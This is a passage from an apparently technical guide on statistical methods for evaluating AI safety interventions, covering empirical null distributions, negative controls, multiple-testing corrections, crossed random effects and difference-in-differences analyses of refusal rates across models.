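Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, applied this idea to genetics, where one study may compare two groups of patients on thousands of genes. In the model, a comparison has no real effect with probability $p_0$, and its z-value then has density $f_0$. Otherwise the density is $f_1$. All the z-values together have the density

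$$f(z) = p_0 f_0(z) + (1-p_0) f_1(z).$$

Efron assumes that $p_0$ is at least 0.90 and that most z-values near zero come from null comparisons, so the middle of the histogram has nearly the same shape as $f_0$. If $f_0$ is normal with mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, then near zero

$$\log f(z) \approx c + \frac{\delta_0}{\sigma_0^2}\,z - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The analyst fits a parabola to the log of the smoothed histogram around zero. Its curvature gives $\sigma_0$, and its slope at zero then gives $\delta_0$. The fit ignores the tails, where most real effects should be. Efron calls the fitted distribution the empirical null.

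Suppose a safety team makes 300 comparisons, counts changes towards safer behaviour as positive, and fits a null with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.5. The invented benchmark's z-value of 2.8 becomes

$$\frac{2.8 - 0.3}{1.5} = 1.67,$$

and its p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.095.

The choice of null can determine a study's result. Efron reanalysed a comparison of two inherited forms of breast cancer, using a standard procedure that aims to keep false discoveries to 10% of those reported. He found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical one. In an HIV study, where the fitted standard deviation was only 0.75, switching to the empirical null raised the number of genes from 22 to 180.

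A null distribution can be too wide because the standard errors ignore correlation between measurements. In the breast cancer study, measurements from different patients were correlated, but the formula assumed independence. A permutation test did not reveal the problem, because shuffling the patients' labels gave almost exactly the theoretical null. Ignoring groups of paraphrases has a similar effect. The invented benchmark has a design effect of 2.2, so null z-values based on the paired formula would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.2}$, or 1.48.

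Correlation between comparisons can also change the spread of the null z-values, even if each one has exactly the right distribution on its own. Correlated z-values tend to be large together or small together, so some sets are wider than theory predicts and others narrower. Efron estimates that the correlation in the breast cancer data could easily produce a standard deviation of 1.10 instead of the theoretical 1. Even this small increase more than doubles the number of null z-values below −3.

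### When most effects are real

Safety training is often meant to change behaviour broadly, which conflicts with the assumption that at least 90% of comparisons are null. Suppose a team tests 200 categories of harmful request, and the intervention lowers compliance by two standard errors in each. The z-values and the fitted null both centre on 2. A category with a z-value of 2.8 is only 0.8 above the centre, so the team might report no effect from an intervention that worked in every category. The fit treats the average effect as bias, so the test can detect only categories that responded differently from the rest.

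An analyst can't resolve this from the z-values alone. Efron notes that, without a restriction on $f_0$, one can always move part of $f_1$ into it and get the same histogram. The method is better suited to searching for side effects, such as checking a narrow steering vector against hundreds of behaviours it probably doesn't affect.

The team also has to decide which comparisons belong together. In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the paper, Efron warns that the right set is not always everything the investigator tested. Refusal rates and arithmetic scores may have quite different errors, so a null fitted to both could be too wide for one and too narrow for the other.

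### Negative controls

Medical researchers avoid assuming that most effects are null by choosing negative controls in advance, which are outcomes that the treatment should not affect. For example, *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* reports that Martijn Schuemie and colleagues used ingrown nails as a negative control when comparing the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin. Neither drug should cause ingrown nails, so a difference between the two groups of patients indicates bias or chance.

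Schuemie and colleagues proposed using many such controls to estimate a null distribution, as *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* explains. The calculation has to separate bias from sampling error. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats the biases of the controls as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the new estimate $\hat\beta$ has standard error $s$ and the true effect is zero, then

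$$\hat\beta \sim N(\mu,\ \sigma^2 + s^2).$$

The spread of the control estimates includes their own sampling errors, so the fit must subtract these to obtain $\sigma$.

For a safety intervention, the controls could be spelling, arithmetic and the language of the answer. Suppose that scores on 30 such measures shift by −1 point on average, with $\sigma = 2$ points after the subtraction. The fall of 5 points in compliance, with its paired standard error of 1.79, then gives

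$$z = \frac{-5-(-1)}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1.79^2}} = -1.49,$$

for a p-value of about 0.14. Adding items reduces $s$ but not $\sigma$. Even with unlimited items, compliance would have to move by at least 3.9 points from the controls' average to be significant at the 5% level.

The effect of calibration varies greatly between studies. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 negative controls and a significance threshold of 0.00625. About 0.14 false positives would be expected by chance, but ten controls were significant. After calibration, none of the controls or the eight skin diseases under study were significant. The result for the controls is a weak check, because the null distribution was estimated from those same controls. By contrast, in *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*,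 between 91% and 96% of the controls' 95% confidence intervals included the value for no effect, and calibration hardly changed the p-values.

The method assumes that the bias in the main result is exchangeable with the biases in the controls. This is a strong assumption for language models. *Safety for Whom?* found a much larger gap between training seeds for over-refusal than for unsafe answers, and arithmetic may vary less than either. If the controls vary less than refusals do, the estimated $\sigma$ is too small and the test produces too many false positives.

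Researchers can also vary the treatment instead of the outcome. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* fitted its null distribution to 38 drugs with no known causal link to the disease. Placebo interventions serve the same purpose for language models, with the advantage that a team can measure them on the refusal benchmark itself.

### CleanScore: private questions as controls

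Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, applied negative controls to benchmark contamination, the problem that a model may have seen the questions during training. They tested five open-weight models on 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each item had its published wording and two new wordings with the same answer. For item $i$, the score difference is

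$$D_i = Y_{i,\text{public}} - \tfrac12\left(Y_{i,\text{new 1}} + Y_{i,\text{new 2}}\right),$$

where each $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

A positive average might mean that the model remembers the published wording, or that the new wordings are harder. To measure the effect of rewriting alone, Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 mathematics problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, and rewrote each twice. The average gap on these controls, $b_C$, stands in for the gap that the benchmark would show without any exposure, $b_B$. Opoku and Banahene assume only that the two gaps differ by at most a chosen radius $\rho$.

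If the interval for the benchmark gap runs from $L$ to $U$, and the interval for the control gap from $L_C$ to $U_C$, the interval for the effect of exposure is

$$[\,L - U_C - \rho,\ \ U - L_C + \rho\,].$$

On GSM8K, OLMo-2-7B scored 1.5 points higher on the published wording, with a 95% interval of ±4.5 points. Its control gap was 1.7 ± 8.1 points. For the combination to have 95% coverage, each part needs a 97.5% interval, which widens the two margins to about 5.1 and 9.3 points. The estimated effect of exposure is −0.2 points, and with a radius of 2 points, its interval runs from roughly −17 to +16.

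Opoku and Banahene required both the benchmark interval and the combined interval to exclude zero before claiming an advantage. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met this rule, but the rule often misses real advantages. In simulations with a true advantage of 10 points, it detected the advantage in 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits, while the benchmark interval alone detected it in 96% and 100%, respectively. With 800 benchmark items and 200 controls, the rule's detection rate on GSM8K rose to 58%.

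Opoku and Banahene show why it is a mistake to treat the control gap as known, even though doing so would make the intervals much narrower. SmolLM2-1.7B had a control gap of −8.8 points on 40 science questions, with an interval of ±11.0. If they had ignored that uncertainty, the model would have appeared to gain between 5 and 15 points from exposure to ARC, which would have been the study's only positive finding.

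Analysts choose the radius by judgement, and a radius that is too small makes the intervals unreliable. In a simulation with 800 items of each kind and a true mismatch of 5 points, the interval contained the true effect 44.5% of the time with a radius of zero and 93.1% with a radius of 2.5 points.

An experiment that deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the GSM8K items, with four seeds per model, showed a more basic limitation of the audit. Compared with items left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen rewrites. The audit uses the rewrites as controls and measures only the difference in accuracy between the two wordings, so it missed an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). A safety team could compare published harmful requests with rewrites in the same way, but refusals learned from the published requests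 might carry over to the rewrites too.

### Correcting for many tests

A team that tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the intervention did nothing. This chance is called the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% whether or not the tests are correlated. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated, because 20 nearly identical tests are hardly more likely to produce a false positive than one.

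A permutation test can take the correlation into account. In each relabelled data set, the analyst calculates a z-value for every subgroup and records only the largest. A subgroup's result in the original data is significant if its z-value exceeds 95% of these maxima. Each relabelling must apply to all the subgroups at once, so that items shared between subgroups keep the tests correlated. The analyst has to compare z-values rather than raw averages because the averages of the smallest subgroups vary most, and would produce nearly all the maxima and set a threshold too high for the other subgroups.

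Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict. This rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported results, with the share counted as zero when there are none to report, a definition that Cai (2008), in *Comment*, writes out formally. The usual procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

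$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the accepted rate. It then reports the $k$ smallest. Suppose the smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. With $q = 0.05$, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure reports three results. Bonferroni reports only one.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependence. Efron illustrates the idea with a prostate cancer study in which 17 of 6,033 genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, where the null distribution predicted 2.68. About 2.68/17, or 16%, of those genes are therefore probably false discoveries. The correction depends on having the right null distribution. If the null distribution is too narrow, the predicted number is too small, and the list will contain more false discoveries than the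 analyst intended.

The right correction depends on how the results will be used. If a team will read the answers in every flagged subgroup, it can tolerate a few false alarms, so controlling the false-discovery rate is sensible. A published claim about one particular subgroup needs family-wise control. Neither correction helps show that no subgroup became less safe, because a stricter threshold makes real harm easier to miss.

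### An audit of 738 subgroups

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, used the largest-statistic method to study how language models judge people. They described 10,000 invented Indian people with six attributes, including gender identity, sexual orientation, caste and religion. Thirteen open models and one closed model rated each person on 82 questionnaire items. To find out whether any two attributes together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects, the researchers tested all 738 pairs of values (cells) with at least 50 people.

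Their test works as follows:

1. Fit a regression in which each attribute value has its own effect and there are no interactions.
2. For each cell, calculate how far the average answers lie from the regression's prediction.
3. Create 2,000 null data sets by randomly flipping the signs of each person's residuals and adding them back to the predictions. Refit the regression each time.
4. Standardise every cell's distance, using the mean and standard deviation of that cell's observed and null values.
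5. Report the cells whose standardised distance exceeds 95% of the largest values from the null data sets.

Standardising is essential here, because the biggest cells contain over twenty times as many people as the smallest.

The null data sets in step 3 retain the separate effect of each attribute. Earlier audits of combined effects used various tests, but their null hypothesis was always that identity has no effect at all. Rahul and colleagues represented this hypothesis by shuffling the identity labels, which removes the separate effects along with the interactions. The earlier audits also often used a different statistic, which measures whether a combination lies further from the average than either of its attributes does alone. Rahul and colleagues tried this statistic on synthetic data with separate effects but no interactions. Shuffling the labels produced an average of 66.1 falsely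 significant cells per data set, because the separate effects alone were enough to make a cell significant. Flipping the residuals produced an average of 0.03.

With their own statistic, 8.7% of the synthetic data sets had at least one false cell when they combined the answers into nine scales, and 4.7% when they kept the items separate. The higher figure may be due to chance, as its confidence interval begins at 4.7%. It rose to 20% when they rounded the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire. Rounding creates small but real departures from additivity, so the resulting cells are not strictly false positives, but they don't show how the model treats identity.

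In the models' real answers, the test flagged an average of 22 cells (3.0%) per open model on the scale scores. A safety team could use the same method to find combinations of subject and language where an intervention worked unusually well or badly.

### Errors in the estimated null

Estimating the null distribution adds uncertainty. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 comparisons, estimating the null's centre and width made the estimated false-discovery rates two to three times as variable near the threshold for calling a result interesting. The standard errors were 0.056 for the centre and 0.029 for the width. If these errors scale with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, they would be about 0.3 and 0.16 with 50 comparisons, which is enough to move a borderline result across the threshold.

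Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, reports a case in which this uncertainty removed the only significant finding. Like Opoku and Banahene, the paper looks for benchmark contamination, but in the model's internal activations. Braun trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read these activations, to tell suspect benchmark items from reference items the model had never seen. A probe may succeed because the model recognises the suspect items, or just because the two sets of texts differ in style.

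Braun therefore compared the probe's accuracy $a_\ell$ across the model's layers, and subtracted a placebo baseline $a_\ell^{\text{plc}}$:

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\bigl(a_\ell - a_\ell^{\text{plc}}\bigr), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0.$$

Because the weights sum to zero, an advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out. The baseline comes from probes that separate two parts of the reference set. The model has seen neither part, so any success the probes have must come from differences in the text. Braun split the reference items by a surface feature of the text, choosing the split that was about as easy to separate at the first layer as the real comparison. A permutation test then shuffled the labels "suspect" and "reference" but kept the baseline fixed.

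The main tests used two models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with a random selection of items from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. One model was trained on the items 7 times and the other 50 times. For each model, the probe used either the full item or only the question, which made four tests.

| Copies in training | Text read | p-value, baseline fixed | Baseline's SD ÷ null's SD | p-value, baseline uncertain |
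|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full item | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full item | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The p-value of 0.0075 would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. But it came from the model with less exposure, and the statistic had the opposite sign when the probe read only the question. The result was not significant without the baseline correction.

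Braun then re-estimated the baseline with eight random seeds for the split. In all four tests, the baseline varied more than the permutation null. To account for this, Braun added a random normal error with the baseline's standard deviation to each permuted value. In the significant test, that standard deviation was 1.31 times the null's, and since variances add, the null became $\sqrt{1+1.31^2} = 1.65$ times as wide. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a z-value of 2.43, and dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47, or a p-value of about 0.07. Braun's simulation gave 0.0745, and the study reports no evidence of contamination.

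The new p-value is also uncertain. A standard deviation estimated from eight normal values has a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate, so the p-value could range from roughly 0.03 to 0.20. The calculation also assumes that the baseline and the main result are independent, although they share reference items. Braun recommends treating results this close to the threshold as unresolved. Averaging the baseline over many splits would reduce the error from the split, but not from the choice of reference items.

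Braun had tested the method on simulated activations without finding this problem. In the simulation, the feature used for splitting was closely related to the actual differences between items. On real text it was only a rough proxy, so the split was closer to arbitrary and the baseline changed more from seed to seed.

In the simulations, the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 21.7% when Braun estimated the baseline from half as many items as the main comparison instead of an equal number. A probe trained on fewer items is less accurate, and the loss differs between layers, so the weights don't cancel it. The increase appeared in only one of the two simulators, but Braun now requires a reference set twice the size of the suspect set, with half for the comparison and half for the baseline. The same precaution applies to placebo models whenever a score depends on the amount of data used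 to produce it.

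## Interventions tested on several models

The 5-point fall in the invented example was measured on one model. A paper might make the broader claim that the recipe makes models of this kind safer. Repeating a study of that claim would mean choosing other models, so the models are a sample, just as the requests are. Ten thousand requests answered by one model don't show how much the recipe's effect varies between models.

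### Clark's argument about words

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this kind of mistake in 1973, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his example. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests them on many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds one for verbs. Both results may hold up when the same words are tested on new people, because each result depends on the words chosen. The experimenters treated their words as fixed, as if other words would have given the same result.

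Ball and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-4. They asked it 500 times how often "mango" appeared in a random list of 20 fruits, and it was right 48.2% of the time. Rewording the question raised accuracy to 76.2%. Replacing "mango" and "peach" in the lists with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 points, but it accounts only for the random choice of lists.

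Forster and Dickinson found in simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, that tests that ignore variation among either people or words can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

According to Schuurman (2011), Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in reply to Clark that matching the words in the two conditions greatly reduces the bias. Using the same benchmark items with and without the intervention is the closest possible match, but the intervention may still work better on some requests or models than on others.

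### Five models and two standard errors

Suppose the team applies its recipe to four more models and tests all five on the same 400 requests. Compliance changes by −5, −9, −1, −7 and −3 points, for an average of −5.

One analyst averages the five models' changes within each group of paraphrases and calculates a standard error of 1.5 points from the spread across the 80 groups. The p-value is about 0.001. This analysis treats the models as fixed, so it supports a claim about the average change in these five models on new requests.

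Another analyst uses only the five models' average changes. Their standard deviation is 3.16 points, so the standard error is $3.16/\sqrt5 = 1.41$. The mean change divided by this standard error is 3.54. The p-value is 0.024, using a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom to allow for the small sample. This result supports a claim about new models, but only on the same requests. Wolsiefer describes the same limit in psychology, where ignoring variation between stimuli restricts a finding to the stimuli used.

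Clark's remedy covers both. With $F_1$ and $F_2$ as the squares of the two ratios, it calculates

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\min F'} = \frac{1}{F_1}+\frac{1}{F_2}.$$

This amounts to adding the two variances, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1.41^2+1.5^2} = 2.06$ points and a p-value of about 0.03. The method is conservative because both variances include the noise specific to each model-request pair, so adding them counts that noise twice.

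### Crossed random effects

A regression can separate these sources of variation. Let $y_{mic}$ be the score of model $m$ on item $i$ in condition $c$, with $x_c = 0$ for the original version and $x_c = 1$ for the modified one:

$$y_{mic} = \mu + u_m + w_i + x_c(\delta + a_m + b_i) + \epsilon_{mic}.$$

Here $u_m$ is model $m$'s general tendency to comply, $w_i$ is how easily item $i$ elicits compliance, and $\delta$ is the average effect of the intervention. The effect differs from that average by $a_m$ on model $m$ and by $b_i$ on item $i$. The terms $u_m$, $w_i$, $a_m$ and $b_i$ are random effects, so the regression treats them as draws from distributions and estimates the variances. They are crossed because every model answers every item.

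Subtracting the original score from the modified one removes $u_m$ and $w_i$:

$$d_{mi} = \delta + a_m + b_i + e_{mi}.$$

With $M$ models and $n$ independent items, the average difference has the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Mn}}.$$

More items shrink only the second and third terms. Taking each group of paraphrases as one item, standard deviations of 2 points for $a_m$, 9 for $b_i$ and 22 for $e_{mi}$ fit the invented results. They give these standard errors, in points:

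| Models | 80 groups | 800 groups | Unlimited groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Even with unlimited requests, a t-test on five models has an 80% chance of detecting a true average effect only if that effect is at least about 3.4 points. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* gives methods for planning similar psychology studies, in which both participants and stimuli are samples.

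The term $a_m$ is essential for a claim about models in general, but it is hard to estimate. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) started with a regression in which effects could vary between language models and between languages, then removed these varying effects until the software could fit the regression, which left only the intercepts. In a safety study, an intercepts-only regression would keep $u_m$ and $w_i$, which the pairing already removes, and drop $a_m$ and $b_i$. If the effect varied between models, the standard error would be too small for a claim about new models.

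*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning, using a regression that includes a random effect for each variant of a model. According to the paper, this term is needed to estimate how much reasoning helps across base models. The regression also includes a random effect for model family, which matters if, for example, three of five models come from one developer and respond similarly to an intervention.

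*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian analysis that allows the effect of one predictor, the number of pieces a model splits each word into, to vary across seven models. A prior distribution for a variance can prevent an implausible estimate of zero, but with so few models it may also strongly influence the result. A standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed effects has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

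### Treated and untreated models

Researchers can't always apply an intervention themselves. Suppose they test twelve commercial models in January and June, and three developers add the same safety filter in March. Compliance falls from 15% to 8% in the three treated models and from 14% to 12% in the other nine. The difference-in-differences is the change in the treated models minus the change in the untreated ones:

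$$\hat\tau = (8-15)-(12-14) = -5 \text{ points}.$$

The subtraction removes anything that shifted all the models equally, such as a new version of the judge. It isolates the filter's effect only if, without the filter, the treated models would have changed by the same average amount as the untreated ones.

For a placebo test, the researchers recalculate $\hat\tau$ as if a different set of three models had received the filter, and repeat this for every possible set. Three models can be chosen from twelve in 220 ways, so if the real choice gives the largest fall, the one-sided p-value is 1/220, or 0.0045. With only one treated model there are twelve choices, so the one-sided p-value can't be below 1/12, or 0.083, regardless of the number of requests.

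If every model receives the intervention, there are no untreated models to swap with, so the analyst can instead flip the signs of all of a model's changes together. Compliance fell in all five models in the earlier example, but the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give with five models is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$. The t-test gave 0.024 for the same five numbers because it assumes normally distributed effects, which five numbers are too few to check.

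Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used reassignment to compare four Chinese and four American models. They asked whether the gap in refusals between the two groups was larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. Their difference-in-differences compares kinds of request instead of dates:

| Developer's country | Political requests refused | Other harmful requests refused | Difference |
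|---|---|---|---|
| China | 88.8% | 100.0% | −11.2 |
| United States | 64.7% | 94.3% | −29.6 |

The estimate was $-11.2-(-29.6) = 18.4$ points. The test gave a p-value of 0.243, or 17 of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four. Much of the estimate came from two American models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which refused political requests 64 and 34 points less often than the others. Without these two models, the estimate was −0.9 points. The comparison used 116 prompts, and adding more would not have made the result depend less on the choice of models.

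### Why clustered standard errors fail with few models

Clustering by model does not solve the problem when there are only a few models, because the clustered formula needs many clusters. In the five-model example it gives a standard error of $\sqrt{40}/5 = 1.26$ points, where 40 is the sum of the squared deviations from the average. This is smaller than 1.41 because the formula does not correct for estimating the average from the same five numbers. The ratio of the average effect to this standard error is 3.95, which gives a p-value below 0.0001 when compared with a normal distribution. If the effects were normally distributed with an average of zero, this test would have a false-positive rate of about 15% at the 5% level.

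Having few treated models is worse. With one treated model and eleven untreated ones, the regression fits the treated model's average change exactly. Its deviation is therefore zero, and the clustered formula omits its variation, which accounts for most of the uncertainty. If all twelve changes had the same normal distribution, a test at the nominal 5% level would falsely report an effect in about 60% of studies.

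*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) examines one difference-in-differences method. In one of its simulation designs, two standard tests rejected a true null hypothesis about a third of the time. A cluster jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, was much more reliable, but it could still produce far too many false positives when few clusters were treated. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to report the number of clusters and to use bias-corrected methods when there are few.

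The wild cluster bootstrap is another common remedy. Liu and colleagues used the following version:

1. Refit the regression with the effect set to zero, and save its predictions and residuals.
2. Draw one random weight for each model, multiply all of that model's residuals by it, and add them back to the predictions.
3. Estimate the effect in these artificial data, and divide it by its clustered standard error.
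4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of ratios at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Giving all of a model's answers the same weight preserves the correlation among them. If the weights are +1 and −1, the procedure closely resembles flipping signs by model, and in the five-model example it gives the same p-value of 0.0625. Liu and colleagues used six possible weights, $\pm\sqrt{1/2}$, $\pm1$ and $\pm\sqrt{3/2}$, which provide more combinations when there are few clusters. The extra combinations add no information about how other models would behave.

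*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reports that the bootstrap worked well with as few as five clusters in influential 2008 simulations, but performed poorly in later simulations with few treated clusters. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the available proof that the bootstrap works with a small number of clusters appears to require that the regression's predictors have similar distributions in every cluster.

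### One estimate with two p-values

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are less likely to help with collective action in particular. They wrote requests for help with either organising other people, such as for a lawful petition, or working alone, such as on an opinion piece. The requests covered both political and apolitical subjects. Four Chinese models each answered 228 requests.

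Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27.1 points on political subjects and by 8.3 points on apolitical ones, a difference of 18.8 points. The p-value for this difference was 0.037 when Liu and colleagues clustered by topic and 0.26 when they used the wild cluster bootstrap over the four models. The topic-clustered test concerns how these four models would respond to new topics, while the bootstrap concerns how Chinese models in general would respond.

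On political subjects, asking for help with organising raised refusals by 49 points in Doubao, 42 in Qwen3.8 Max and 19 in Kimi K2.6, and lowered them by 2 in DeepSeek. A two-sided sign-flip test on these four effects gives a p-value of 4/16, or 0.25. The lowest p-value this test can give with four models is 0.125. Testing more topics would not change DeepSeek's response or show how common such a response is among Chinese models.

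The paper's regression table gives a standard error, clustered by model, of 8.2 points and marks the result as significant at the 5% level. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error gives a p-value of about 0.02 under a normal distribution, but about 0.11 under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models.

A different result was much more consistent across the four models, which all refused political requests more often when the requests concerned China than when they concerned a foreign country, by between 38 and 79 points. The paper reports a bootstrap p-value below 0.001, which is lower than its formula allows. Whenever all four models draw the same weight, the bootstrap ratio is as far from zero as the observed one. This happens in 6 of the 1,296 combinations of weights, so the p-value should be at least about 0.005. The software may have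 missed these ties because of rounding. The effect is clear in each of the four models, but four models are too few to justify so small a p-value for Chinese models in general.

### When developers choose which models to treat

Reassigning treatment among models is valid if every assignment was equally likely, or if the models' changes are exchangeable for some other reason. Developers don't choose at random which models to treat. Liu and colleagues prefer reassignment to the bootstrap because it has "exact size by construction", but they acknowledge that nobody assigned models to countries at random. Chinese and American models may differ in training data, size and many other ways, so their labels may not be exchangeable even if national regulation has no effect.

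A developer might add a filter to a model because it did badly on a benchmark. Suppose twelve models are equally safe, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The model with the worst January score will score about 2.4 points better in June, on average, even if nobody changes it. It will also show the largest improvement more often than one time in twelve, so the placebo test will produce too many false positives.

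The economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed a method for studies with few treated groups and many untreated ones. It uses the changes in the untreated groups to estimate how much a treated group would have varied without the treatment. The method doesn't require random assignment, but it assumes that random errors have the same distribution in treated and untreated groups. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* calls this kind of assumption strong, since differences in group size or in the treatment's effect will often violate it. Differences in starting rates cause a similar problem for language models. With the same number of independent requests, the score of a model that complies with 30% has more than three times the sampling error of one that complies with 2%. If developers apply the intervention to the least safe models, the untreated models will therefore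 understate the error in the treated models' scores.

James MacKinnon and Matthew Webb studied reassignment when groups differ in size. Dividing the estimate by its clustered standard error under every reassignment keeps noisier groups from dominating. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that this usually works better than comparing the raw estimates, but that neither method performs well when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than average. With only one treated model, dividing by the standard error helps little, because the standard error includes none of that model's own variation. The wild cluster bootstrap doesn't require deciding which models might have been treated, since it keeps the actual treated models in every repetition, but it has the weaknesses described above.

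Synthetic controls, a method associated with the economist Alberto Abadie, deal with selection more directly. The analyst builds a weighted average of untreated units that closely follows the treated unit before the intervention, then compares the two afterwards. For the placebo test, the analyst repeats this for each untreated unit as if it had been treated. Applying the method to language models would require many benchmark scores from before the intervention. It would help with selection if developers intervened in response to past scores, but not if they acted on information the scores don't reflect.

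*Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (Arroyo, 2025) used this method to study limits on late-night alcohol sales. With only six comparison towns, the smallest possible p-value was 1/7, or 0.143. Arroyo added seven placebos with false, earlier start dates for the law, which lowered the minimum to 1/14, or 0.071. The real estimate was more extreme than all 13 placebos, so its p-value equalled that minimum, which is still above 0.05. The added placebos also require assuming that false dates in San Juan are comparable to false treatments in other towns.

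A team with access to the models' weights can avoid the selection problem by copying each model. It can fine-tune one copy on safety data and another on placebo data, then run a sign-flip test on the differences between the two copies. With twelve models, the smallest two-sided p-value would be $2/2^{12}$, or about 0.0005. If the budget allows only one fine-tuned copy per model, the team can randomly choose which models receive the safety data. Reassigning the labels then gives a valid test of the sharp null hypothesis for those models, however different they are. A claim about other models still depends on how the team chose the twelve.

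## False-positive rates measured on data with no effect

A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in at most 5% of studies where nothing changed. The rate may be higher if the test's assumptions, such as independence between requests, don't hold on a given benchmark. An analyst can check by running the test many times on data with no effect and counting the false positives.

### Making the data and counting rejections

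The data must contain no effect but have the same dependence as the real study. On the invented benchmark, the analyst could toss a coin for each of the 400 requests and swap the two models' answers if it lands heads. Repeating this gives thousands of tables with no effect. McNemar's exact test reports a change in 3.6% of these tables, the rate calculated earlier.

The analyst could instead toss one coin per group to decide whether to swap the answers to all five paraphrases. This also removes the effect but keeps the correlation within groups. If that correlation is 0.3, as before, the same test reports a change in about 17% of the tables (by the normal approximation). Swapping answers one request at a time can't reveal this high false-positive rate because it removes the correlation that causes it.

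If the true false-positive rate is $a$ and the analyst makes $R$ independent data sets, the measured rate has a standard error, known as the Monte Carlo error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{R}}.$$

The standard error of a measured false-positive rate near 5% is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 data sets and 0.5 points with 2,000. If a test's true rate is 5%, it will produce between 4 and 16 false positives in 200 data sets about 97% of the time, so a measured rate between 2% and 8% is consistent with a correct test. An 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 6% from one of 5% requires about 3,900 data sets. Strict thresholds are harder to check because false positives are rarer. At the Bonferroni threshold for 18 comparisons, even 10,000 data sets would produce only about 28, with a standard deviation of about 5.

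Economists have long used this kind of check. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) describes a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan took data from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment to some states. The true effect was zero, so a 95% confidence interval should have included zero 95% of the time. This happened only with methods that allowed for correlation between repeated observations of the same state, for instance by clustering by state.

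*Synthetic Difference in Differences* repeats the exercise, but chooses the treated states in a pattern modelled on real policy decisions and simulates the outcomes from a model fitted to the survey. Simulation gives more control, but the simulated data contain only the kinds of dependence that the fitted model includes.

In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues ran a similar check on brain imaging. They compared groups of healthy people scanned at rest. The groups should not have differed, but common methods for finding clusters of brain activity produced far too many false positives.

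The check can also help an analyst choose a level of clustering. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends adding an imaginary treatment to the real regression many times. If errors are correlated within states, tests that cluster by state should reject at roughly the right rate, and tests that cluster more finely should reject too often. A safety team unsure whether to cluster by paraphrase group or by topic could swap the model labels on all items in a topic together, then see whether the test clustered by paraphrase group still rejects about 5% of the time.

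### Two sets of paraphrases for the same message

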